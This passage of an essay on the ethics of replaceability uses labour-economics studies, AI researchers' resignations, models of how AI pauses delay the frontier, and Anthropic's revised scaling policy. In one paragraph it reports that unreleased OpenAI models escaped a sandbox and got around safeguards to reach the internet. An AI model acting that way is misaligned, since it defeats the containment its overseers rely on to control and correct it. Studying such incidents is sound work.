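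Where workers change occupations readily, S is large and the share is small. Most of what a job achieves would then happen without you, and the main thing you control is the money, which is roughly MacAskill's conclusion. But workers also choose jobs by their values, and those who avoid an industry on principle make its labour scarcer. MacAskill says that controversial careers often pay more because fewer people want them. An employer has to pay that premium only if too few people will take the job at the ordinary wage. So the extra pay that attracts a philanthropist to such a job is also a sign that other people's refusals are costing the industry money.

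Kuhn raises a different objection, that some firms don't have a fixed number of posts to fill. He gives the example of Jane Street, a trading firm that, by his account, hires everyone good enough who comes along. (He does not think it does anything unethical.) If you turn down a firm like this, it has one fewer employee, because it hires nobody in your place. In the formula, D is infinite and none of your refusal is offset. Kuhn's evidence is his own experience in software and finance, which he calls "highly anecdotal".

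Christiano replied that somebody has to decide what counts as good enough. Firms raise their hiring standards when more traders enter finance, because profitable trades become harder to find, and lower them when traders leave. So even if hiring you wouldn't make a firm turn anyone else away at the time, turning down the job can eventually lead it to hire someone it would otherwise have rejected. That seems right in the long run, but standards may take years to change, and until then Kuhn's description is better.

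Kuhn and Christiano also disagree about what to do when a hiring process is too opaque to analyse. Kuhn would stop relying on replacement altogether. Christiano thinks people should fall back on the simple economic estimate, because they have no special reason to assume that one refusal means one worker fewer.

In 2015, 80,000 Hours published its partial retraction. Todd wrote that people were using replaceability to ignore the harm done by a job in finance, or to dismiss a job at an excellent non-profit because somebody else would do it. Both groups treated an effect that was smaller than it looked as no effect at all. If half of a large harm would have happened anyway, the other half is still a large harm. He added that most moral theories outside consequentialism forbid harming people even if someone else would have done so, and that harmful work can damage a person's character and encourage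 imitators.

In his comment to Kuhn, Todd denied that 80,000 Hours had ever told people their direct impact in a harmful job was zero. In the retraction, 80,000 Hours admitted that it had occasionally suggested direct impact was typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of harmful jobs. Todd apologised, and worried that the idea had put people off joining high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours. He still defended the distinction between what people do directly and what they change, and still thought that someone who gives away 30% of their income is very hard to replace. He suggested asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you.

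### Firms that lost a worker

Employers can only guess what changes when a worker turns down a job. Studying firms after people quit doesn't settle the question either, because people often quit when a firm is already in trouble. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, studied firms after a worker's sudden death instead. They searched German social security records for full-time workers who died before 65 without a hospital stay or a long illness in the previous five years, and found about 34,000 at firms with 3 to 30 full-time employees. They matched each of these firms with a similar one where a worker of the same age, sex and pay band had not died, and compared the two for five years.

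The records count each firm's employees every July. Judging by the matched firms, 87 of every 100 workers who died would still have been at their firm at the first count after the death, and the other 13 would have left by then anyway. But total employment was down by only 34 workers per 100 firms, so the firms had already made up about three-fifths of the loss. By the next July they were 12 workers short per 100 firms, and after that the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

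Replacement was therefore likely and fairly quick, but not cheap. The remaining staff became slightly more likely to stay, and their pay rose by about 0.6% in the first year, mostly among people in the same line of work as the person who died. A firm would have no reason to pay its remaining staff more if it could easily hire an equally good outsider. Over five years the extra pay came to €4,241 per firm, or 13% of the dead worker's annual earnings.

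Jäger and colleagues estimate from these responses that replacing a worker costs a firm between 1.5 and 2.8 years' salary, or about 65% of a year's salary if part of the extra pay was for longer hours. Employers surveyed about hiring and training usually report costs of about one month's pay. The larger estimates depend heavily on a model of how firms set wages, but even the lowest is several times the survey figure. The difference may be partly because employers count advertisements and training courses but leave out the months when a new worker is still learning the job.

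In the model, replacement costs are roughly twice as high in thin local labour markets, where few people nearby do the same job, as in thick ones. But the underlying difference in wage rises is not statistically significant, so the pattern is plausible but weakly supported.

The study is better evidence about resigning than about refusing an offer, because the workers who died had been at their firms for nine years on average and knew things no applicant could. It also doesn't measure the surviving share for a whole industry, since many of the new recruits presumably left other firms short of workers. The records contain no data on output, so a firm back at its old size may still have been doing less work, or worse work.

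Some evidence on the work itself comes from studies of scientists. *Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, examined 112 eminent scientists who died early and unexpectedly. Their collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, looked at the fields such scientists had worked in. Collaborators published less there after a death, but outsiders published considerably more. The outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

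So others did step in, but they did different work. This should worry an eminent scientist who hopes to slow a dangerous field by leaving it. If outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the leading figure, as the 2019 paper suggests, her departure could bring in new people with better ideas. Unlike a scientist who dies, though, one who resigns can at least explain why she left.

### Resigning from an AI company

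Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Both are frontier AI companies, meaning they train the most capable models of their time. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his resignation post. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that people at Anthropic understood the danger but thought nobody else would take enough care, so they had to build the technology themselves. He asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

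Axios' *Scoop* (2026) added that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested, although he still held equity in OpenAI. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he expected that pressure to race would force it to cut corners. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pushing ahead.

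His absence alone probably changed little. Few people know how to train frontier models, and a company that hires everyone good enough has no runner-up to replace him. But after four months he can't have had much knowledge specific to Anthropic, and a small German firm would have closed most of the gap he left within a year. At a guess, the company lost some months of one researcher's work.

The reactions, R in the formula, were much larger. Within about a day the post had more than 115 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI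 companies accountable* (2026) that Coxon's resignation had made him want to explain his own departure sooner.

Few resignations get as much attention as Coxon's. When Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's safeguards research, stepped down in February 2026, he also published a letter, but Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* mocked it for expressing deep concern about "something". Coxon named the companies, said what he thought they were doing wrong and gave up money to say it. People who resign later and make the same points will presumably get less attention.

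Attention alone doesn't slow a company down. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one, according to Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*.

A month later Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create deep learning, asked others to leave too. In his open letter, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), he grants that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack, but he thinks the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough. He also rejects the argument that the United States must build advanced AI before China does, or one American company before another, because he thinks none of them is ready to build it safely.

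Bengio also offers another place to work. LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design, had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany, and he writes that it is short of people. His need for staff gives him an interest in the answer. The alternative job also lowers C for anyone LawZero would hire, since they would give up less good by leaving.

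If many people took his advice at once, the companies would find them harder to replace than Coxon. Jäger and colleagues estimate that each extra recruit costs a firm somewhat more than the one before, and a mass departure would also use up the supply of experienced candidates. But the people most worried about safety would be the ones leaving, and their replacements would be less worried on average.

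### The case for staying

Insiders make that last point most often. Benton describes former colleagues who feel trapped, because if they stop, less conscientious people will replace them, and if they carry on, they may take part in enormous harm. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team and was writing in a personal capacity, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon and Hubinger saw much the same danger but drew opposite conclusions about whether to keep working at Anthropic.

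A careful defence of joining predates these resignations. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in November 2025 to help Anthropic design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he writes that he thinks the company does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. But he doesn't regard the company's overall effect as decisive. He knows people doing good safety work inside organisations he considers much more likely to be harmful, and he thinks what matters is whether his own work at Anthropic does good.

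This argument has the same structure as MacAskill's. The harm would happen without Carlsmith, but he thinks he is especially well suited to this work, so the good he does would be lost. Anyone making such a case has to be easy to replace in the company's harmful work but hard to replace in the good they do themselves. That is plausible for a philosopher who writes about how Claude should behave. It is much less plausible for a pretraining researcher, whose ordinary work is what critics object to, unless the researcher gives away most of their salary or believes that the company's success is itself good for safety.

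Carlsmith lists downsides to joining Anthropic that simply counting workers would miss. His joining may make people trust the company more than they should. Working there may change his views or make him less willing to state them, and it adds to a concentration of safety researchers at one company that already worries him. To limit these effects, he agreed with Anthropic that he could write freely about anything except his own work there, and he planned to manage his finances so that he could leave. Glover similarly argued that accepting a post in weapons research lends the research respectability. A safety researcher probably lends an AI company more respectability than an ordinary engineer does, so the people with the best case for staying are also the ones who most reassure outsiders.

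Insiders disagree even about the comparison Carlsmith relies on. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Shaya Zarkesh, who led the company's research infrastructure team, left partly because he "no longer felt confident" that its existence made the world better off. Neither man can observe the world without Anthropic, and a researcher who receives a salary and shares from the company has a reason to imagine that world as worse.

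### If AI does the research

All of this assumes that a company replaces one person with another. AI companies are trying to get their models to do more of the research, and a model that could do everything a departing researcher did could replace them without months of vacancy or a newcomer to train. In the formula, S would become very large and the surviving share of a refusal would fall towards zero. The company would still have to give something up while chips are scarce, because the computing the model used would have to come from experiments or customers.

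Automation could instead make people harder to replace at work that models can't yet do. If AI writes the code and runs the experiments while people decide what to try and whether to believe the results, each person directs much more work, so losing one leaves more work without direction. There is a hint of this in the German data, where the pay of staff in other occupations tended to fall when a manager died. This suggests that they were less productive without that manager, although the estimates are imprecise. Researchers may become easier to replace at most tasks and harder to replace at a few. Outsiders can't easily check how far this has gone because, as Benton complains, they can't see what happens at the frontier.

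Automation would also reduce the number of people whose consent a company needs. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support a way of deliberately pacing AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Managers have to take such a group seriously while the company depends on its work. If models did most of that work, the signatories could all resign and delay development very little, though they could still tell the public what they had seen. Researchers who might refuse to continue at some later stage therefore have a reason to refuse while the company still needs them.

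## How soon others catch up when an AI company holds back

An AI company might stop training more capable models for a while if enough of its researchers refused to continue, or if its managers came to agree with them. Its competitors could continue, but they would reach the same point later than it would have, so H′ is smaller than H even if replacement is certain. Suppose a technology would do one unit of harm a month over the next 100 months, and one company's refusal delays it by three months. Then H is 100, H′ is 97, and the gain from abstaining is 3 + R − C. C, which here includes whatever good the technology would have done in those three months, may be more than three units. But the delay does reduce harm, and people who say "someone else will do it" often mean only that someone else will do it eventually.

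### How the number of rivals matters

Suppose n rivals could step in, and each does so with chance q, whatever the others do. The chance that they all hold back is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of a replacement is

**p = 1 − (1 − q)^n**

If q is 0.2 and there are two rivals, p is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. With ten rivals, p is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89, so at least one will very likely go ahead even though each will probably hold back. In the earlier example, the excuse worked only if p reached 0.95, which would take 14 such rivals.

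*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) describes a related problem. Several well-meaning people could each release a dangerous result on their own, and each person's estimate of how good or bad the release would be is a bit off. The result gets released if just one of them thinks it worthwhile, so a larger group is more likely to do something harmful even if nobody in it is reckless. The paper concludes that people in this position should give weight to what the rest of the group thinks before acting alone.

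The unilateralist's curse makes the excuse that "someone else will do it anyway" more believable, because it explains why somebody usually does go ahead. It also gives anyone using the excuse a reason to doubt their own judgment. If nine competent peers have looked at the same project and left it alone, the tenth may be the one who has misjudged it most.

The formula holds only if rivals decide independently, and they often don't. Ten companies that face the same regulator or read the same alarming test result may all stop. If their decisions were perfectly correlated, p would stay at 0.2 no matter how many companies there were.

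Science offers some evidence about how often someone else would have made the same discovery. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton drew on 264 cases he had examined with Elinor Barber in which people made the same discovery independently. Two people made the discovery in 179 of these cases, and more than two did in the rest. Merton argued that such cases are the normal pattern, and that many discoveries are credited to one person only because others dropped their own work when they saw the result in print.

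He was probably right about a lot of science, but a list of discoveries that several people made independently can't show how many other discoveries only one person would have made. The time between independent discoveries also varies widely. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, whereas Newton worked out the calculus about ten years before Leibniz did. Someone else was able to do the work in both cases, but if Newton had taken up something else, mathematicians might have had to wait a decade for the calculus.

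If one frontier AI company holds back, another will almost certainly go ahead (p is close to 1), because several are already training models and say they will continue (q is close to 1 for each). The strength of the argument therefore depends on how far behind they are.

### Leads and pauses

A company's lead, L, is the time a follower needs to reach what the leader can do now. If the leader pauses for a time d and the follower keeps its own pace, the frontier (the best that anyone can do) slips by whichever is smaller:

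**delay to the frontier = the smaller of d and L**

| Leader's lead | Pause | Frontier slips by | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | leader about 7 weeks ahead |
| 3 months | 1 year | 3 months | former leader 9 months behind |

A company with a three-month lead would be wrong to say that a six-week pause would change nothing because others would carry on. Its closest rival would still be behind when the pause ended. The company would be right to say that most of a one-year pause would be wasted, because the rival would take the lead after three months.

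Successive pauses also use up the same lead. After two six-week pauses, the company has about a week of lead left, so a third would delay the frontier by a week at most unless the company had pulled ahead again in between. A company that expects to need a long pause later has some reason not to use up its lead early.

The rule changes if followers depend on the leader. Followers can catch up by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one), by stealing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or by copying the methods behind it. When the leader stops, they can still copy everything it has already made, but then they run out of things to copy. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue for this reason in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes in *We Must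 Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

In the extreme case, followers can't get past the leader without its help, and the frontier slips by the full length of any pause. Real followers are somewhere between this and matching the leader's pace. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which would make its research roughly 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. Suppose all the American companies paused for a year, and a Chinese follower closed a three-month gap in three months by copying, then continued alone at about half the old leader's pace. It would spend nine months at the front and make four and a half months' worth of progress. The frontier would end the year seven and a half months late, instead of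 the three months if the follower had matched the leader's pace. One American company pausing alone wouldn't cause this much delay, because its nearest rivals have plenty of computing power too.

Parrack points out that a lead is worth little if a rival can take most of it overnight by stealing model weights. L is the time a follower needs to catch up by the fastest route available, which may be theft.

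### GPT-2 and the gaps since

An early test of holding back came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI was concerned about uses such as spam and fake news, so it published a small version and withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters. It then released bigger versions in stages while it watched for misuse.

In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had built a copy of OpenAI's full model and would publish it. He changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. His copy turned out to be considerably weaker than the original. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two researchers at Brown University, released a 1.5-billion-parameter version, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing to train. OpenAI published the full model in November and said it had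 seen no strong evidence of misuse.

So withholding the model gained about six months before two people with a modest budget caught up. They had a head start, because OpenAI had published a paper explaining how GPT-2 worked, and anyone could see that the method was worth the money. Leahy's reversal also shows that replacement isn't always inevitable, since he was talked out of it.

Matching today's best models takes far more money than matching earlier ones did, but not much more time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. For each major open-weight release, he found the day a publicly available closed model had first scored as high on a common index.

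| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

By 3 December 2026 the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, including the 29 days since its release. Amazon Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives a similar gap of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, and cites an average of four months from the research group Epoch AI.

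These numbers probably understate how long a follower would need on its own. Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The followers could also learn from the leaders' products, so the gap measures how fast they can follow companies that are still advancing. For a single company considering a pause, though, the relevant gap is the one to its closest competitor, usually another company with closed models. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

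### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Amodei gave those figures on 30 November 2026, when he announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close.

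Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026) reports a model's estimate that a six-week pause by a company a few months ahead would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The simple rule predicts a six-week delay at the frontier. The model comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group where Eli Lifland works, and he thinks its estimate is slightly too low.

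The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates how AI speeds up the research that improves AI. It extrapolates from the length of coding tasks that models can complete to when AI can do all of a company's coding. Then it estimates how soon AI will match the best human researcher in "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them), at which point a company no longer needs human researchers. The last stage covers how quickly AI improves itself after that.

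The engine is the same throughout. Research effort is research taste multiplied by the number of experiments a company can get through. Effort raises software efficiency, which is how much capability a company gets from a given amount of training compute:

**growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ (software efficiency)^β**

The exponent β sets how much harder improvements become to find as the easy ones run out. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives "effective compute", which determines how good the next AIs are at coding and research. Those AIs then add to the research effort.

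Delaying a pretraining run interrupts very little of this. Anthropic's researchers still have their current models and can keep running experiments, so software efficiency keeps rising. A run that starts in January instead of November can use whatever they found in December, so it should produce a better model. In most of the project's simulations, more than half of the progress comes from software.

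Companies can also improve the models they already have through reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which a model practises tasks such as coding and gets rewarded for doing them well. According to Lorica (2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*) find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to reach fully automated AI research through reinforcement learning.

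One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a forum post quoting the announcement, wondered whether it was a real pause. If Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation, it might have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that such a public fake pause would probably bring out a whistleblower. If the first reader was right, the true d would be less than six weeks, and only people inside the company could say by how much.

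The company's rivals had lost time too. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI delayed training again in September after a model got around its safeguards to reach the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). A company that pauses loses less of its lead when its nearest follower has paused too.

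### Why a two-week wait can do more than a six-week delay

In the same model, the 14-day waiting period has a larger effect, provided the company keeps it up throughout the takeoff, the period when AI rapidly improves AI. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) is the table's source for superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The other figures in the table are Lifland's medians.

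| Measure | Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks late, once | dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | AI research fully automated | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | nearly all white-collar work automatable | about 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI research fully automated | about 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | nearly all white-collar work automatable | about 3.5–5 months |
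| 60-day wait | superintelligence | 126 days |

The wait recurs with every new model, so its effects add up, and it holds back what drives the takeoff. But research continues during the wait with the company's previous best model, which Gould and Bostock point out is only slightly behind. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who thinks Anthropic's offer is absurdly small, supposes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that six more generations of Claude will follow once AI is building its own successors. Six waits would add up to 84 days if each halted all research, but the modelled delay to superintelligence is less than half of that.

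The lead-and-pause rule still applies to a company that waits alone. If Anthropic had a three-month lead and kept up a 60-day wait by itself, a rival would reach superintelligence before the 126 days were up, so the frontier would be delayed by only about three months. Amodei proposes a law requiring all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days, under which American rivals would no longer limit the delay.

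Restricting research itself would do more. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027, and roughly estimate that this would delay the takeoff by a year. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo favour combining such a cap with a waiting period, because the cap takes effect immediately and the waiting period matters more later.

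All these numbers come from one model with 33 parameters, and its builders say many of its inputs are intuitive guesses. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses eight parameters and predicts almost complete automation of AI research in late 2032. METR has since estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given that a chance of under 4%. They now expect fully automated AI research in 2027.

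Forecasters who misjudged how much AI speeds up research could also misjudge how much a late model slows it down. If a better pretrained model helps researchers far more than the forecasters assume, the true effect of Anthropic's delay could be weeks. Unless the delay runs past January or other companies respond to it, the effect can't be much more than six weeks, because even stopping all of Anthropic's work for six weeks would set the company back by only about that long. The estimate of "two or three days" is best read as a reason to expect the low end of that range.

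### When the extra time is worth having

Delay has value only if something useful happens in the meantime. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capabilities research. The chance of catastrophe is 75% if the company does dangerous work at full speed, and 51% if it also moves computing power from customers to safety research early on. The best rule Gan tested that slowed capabilities research as well lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. These percentages depend on assumptions that nobody can check yet. But slowing down has a drawback in Gan's model, because a company that takes longer over each step is exposed for longer to the risks of the models it has at that step.

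Some of the delay may be undone later. Larsen and colleagues warn that if companies keep discovering better training methods without using them, progress will jump when the limit ends. They still think a delay is worthwhile unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also sees drawbacks in basing a limit on pretraining loss. Lorica's summary of his argument includes the risk that companies would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

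People disagree about how much extra time would be enough. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei as saying that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks that making it very small would take many years and an agreement with China. Even a delay of two or three days could matter, though, because no one knows exactly when the safety work will be done. This makes it a threshold case, like the butcher's crates of chicken. If the work will finish within the two years after dangerous capabilities would have arrived, and every day is equally likely, then 2.5 extra days raise the chance that it finishes in time by 2.5 ÷ 730, or about a third of a percentage point. For a harm as large as human extinction, that increase could outweigh a great deal of lost revenue.

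The delay helps security more than the modelled number of days suggests. Nobody can steal the weights of a model that doesn't exist yet, so Anthropic's security staff get the full six weeks to prepare for the next one, however quickly the rest of the research moves. If they make theft much harder, followers will have to catch up by a slower route. Anthropic could then end the pause with a more dependable lead than it had before, and have more of it left for a later pause, when AI is doing most of the research.

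## Whether it is better to do it than to leave it to someone worse

A company that pauses until its lead is gone leaves a rival in front. If the rival is more careless, the company can claim that pausing does harm and that it has a duty to carry on. George's older friend hinted at this argument when he worried about the zealous rival. The argument depends on H′ being larger than H.

The replacement may have to be a good deal worse for abstaining to do harm. Leaving aside what the agent gives up (C) and other people's reactions (R), pH′ must be greater than H, so H′ must be greater than H ÷ p. If replacement is certain, a slightly worse replacement is enough. If p is 0.9, the replacement has to do over 11% more harm, and if p is 0.5, more than twice as much.

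### Taking a place or adding one

The laboratory has one post, so if George takes it, his rival can't. But someone who starts a company usually just adds a competitor, and the careless companies stay in business. They do harm whether or not the careful founder enters the market, so they are not replacements, and p may be close to zero.

"Better us than them" is a good argument only where places are limited, so that joining keeps someone else out. The newcomer also has to behave differently from whoever it keeps out, and keep doing so once it has the same investors and deadlines.

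Suppose four AI companies each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. A more careful company, with a 2% chance, is thinking of joining them.

| | Average risk per company | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer stays out | 5% | 18.5% |
| Newcomer takes one company's place | 4.25% | 16.0% |
| Newcomer joins as a fifth company | 4.4% | 20.2% |
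| Newcomer joins, and rivals hurry (5.5% each) | 4.8% | 21.8% |
| Newcomer joins, and rivals copy its precautions (4.5% each) | 4.0% | 18.5% |

The newcomer lowers the average risk per company in every case, but it makes a catastrophe less likely only when it takes another company's place. If the extra competition makes the others cut their testing short, the total risk rises by more than the newcomer's own 2%. The newcomer could then truthfully say that it was the safest company in the industry and had lowered the average risk, even though it had made everyone less safe. To offset the risk it adds, it would have to make its rivals about a tenth safer, after allowing for any testing they cut short because of it.

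A company that joins an industry can also partly take another's place. While chips and experienced researchers are scarce, many of those a new AI company gets would otherwise have gone to its rivals. Over several years, its spending pays for more chips and draws more people into the field, so a smaller share of what it uses comes from rivals. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, which carried on without them, so Anthropic looks more like a fifth company than a replacement for one of the four.

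### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the protections it had to have to the capabilities of its models. The company promised to pause training or delay release if its protections fell behind. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise.

Anthropic reasoned that the danger depends on what all the developers do. If one paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. It now separates the precautions it will take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone.

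"Better us than them" is a stronger argument for staying in the lead in AI than for being one of the companies, because there may be room for any number of companies but only one can lead. If the leader stops, though, a rival still has to catch up, so the harm from a worse leader has to be weighed against the value of the delay.

Earlier versions of the policy had an escape clause. Under version 2, Anthropic could lower its protections if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. To do so, it would have had to admit how dangerous the situation was and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to plan on strong protections and weaken them if competitors didn't match them. It now plans on weaker ones and will strengthen them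 if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. In effect, Anthropic used to assume that p was low until a rival's conduct showed otherwise, and it now assumes that p is high.

This matters most when Anthropic would be the first to cross a dangerous threshold. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company is now willing to do so, and that the risk it adds by going first may not be small at all.

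Anthropic retained a conditional promise for that situation. The promise covers "highly capable" models, which the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines roughly as models that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or that have helped to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. That is sensible, because no competitor can overtake it while the lead lasts.

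The condition may never hold, because leads usually last only a few months. Karnofsky (2026), who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, admits in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it is very hard to know what competitors' models can do, especially the ones they use only internally.

The new policy also has rules for using the argument. If Anthropic judges that AI companies are imposing a high level of risk, and goes ahead partly because its rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must publish what it knows about those rivals' capabilities and protections, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Going ahead also requires approval from the chief executive, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors.

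Few people who say "someone worse would do it" have to write down who that is and how much worse they are. Anthropic does, but it makes the estimate itself and has to bring in outside reviewers only under narrow conditions. Williams and Freund say Anthropic will be "grading its own homework".

Anthropic has since softened its position a little. In April it clarified that it might pause in circumstances the policy doesn't list, and the July version adds that it "would strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic still listed that version as current on 2 December, by which time it had also announced its training delay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news of that pause. Investors evidently don't punish every delay, though a long one would test their patience more.

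### What the critics said

Karnofsky's defence of the change is mostly about R. He expects that a company pausing alone today would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals recruit and raise money. He also thinks some companies close behind the frontier would treat the pause as an opportunity. As for what a company would give up, he believes that meeting the security requirements people expected for the next generations of models could have meant stopping for years. He thinks a lone pause might be right in some future situation, but he doesn't trust anyone to define that situation in advance.

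Williams and Freund had never thought it likely that Anthropic would pause, and they think it is better to admit this than to leave in place a promise nobody will honour. But they put R higher than Karnofsky does. A company that stopped work would send a credible signal that the danger was serious, and publishing a report that called the risk unacceptable, then releasing the model anyway, would not get the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Mowshowitz agrees that endorsing the logic of a race makes others less willing to make sacrifices.

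He also gives reasons to doubt that Anthropic's differences from its rivals will last. Many people, including him, once understood that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic may never have strictly promised this, but some people chose jobs or supported the company because of it. By spring 2026, he thought its models were very clearly at the frontier. Other people took comfort in Anthropic's promise to pause. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would stop, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear". Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to drop a promise it wasn't going to keep, but should still face consequences for breaking it.

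So Anthropic dropped two of the things that were supposed to make it better than its replacement once they threatened its competitive position. It has kept others. In May 2025 it introduced stronger protections against people using its models to make chemical and biological weapons, and it has promised to maintain them whatever its rivals do. This suggests that H′ is larger than H, but by less than Anthropic's supporters had reason to expect in 2023. A company that always keeps up with its rivals can be more careful than they are only in ways that don't slow it down much.

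### The race to the top

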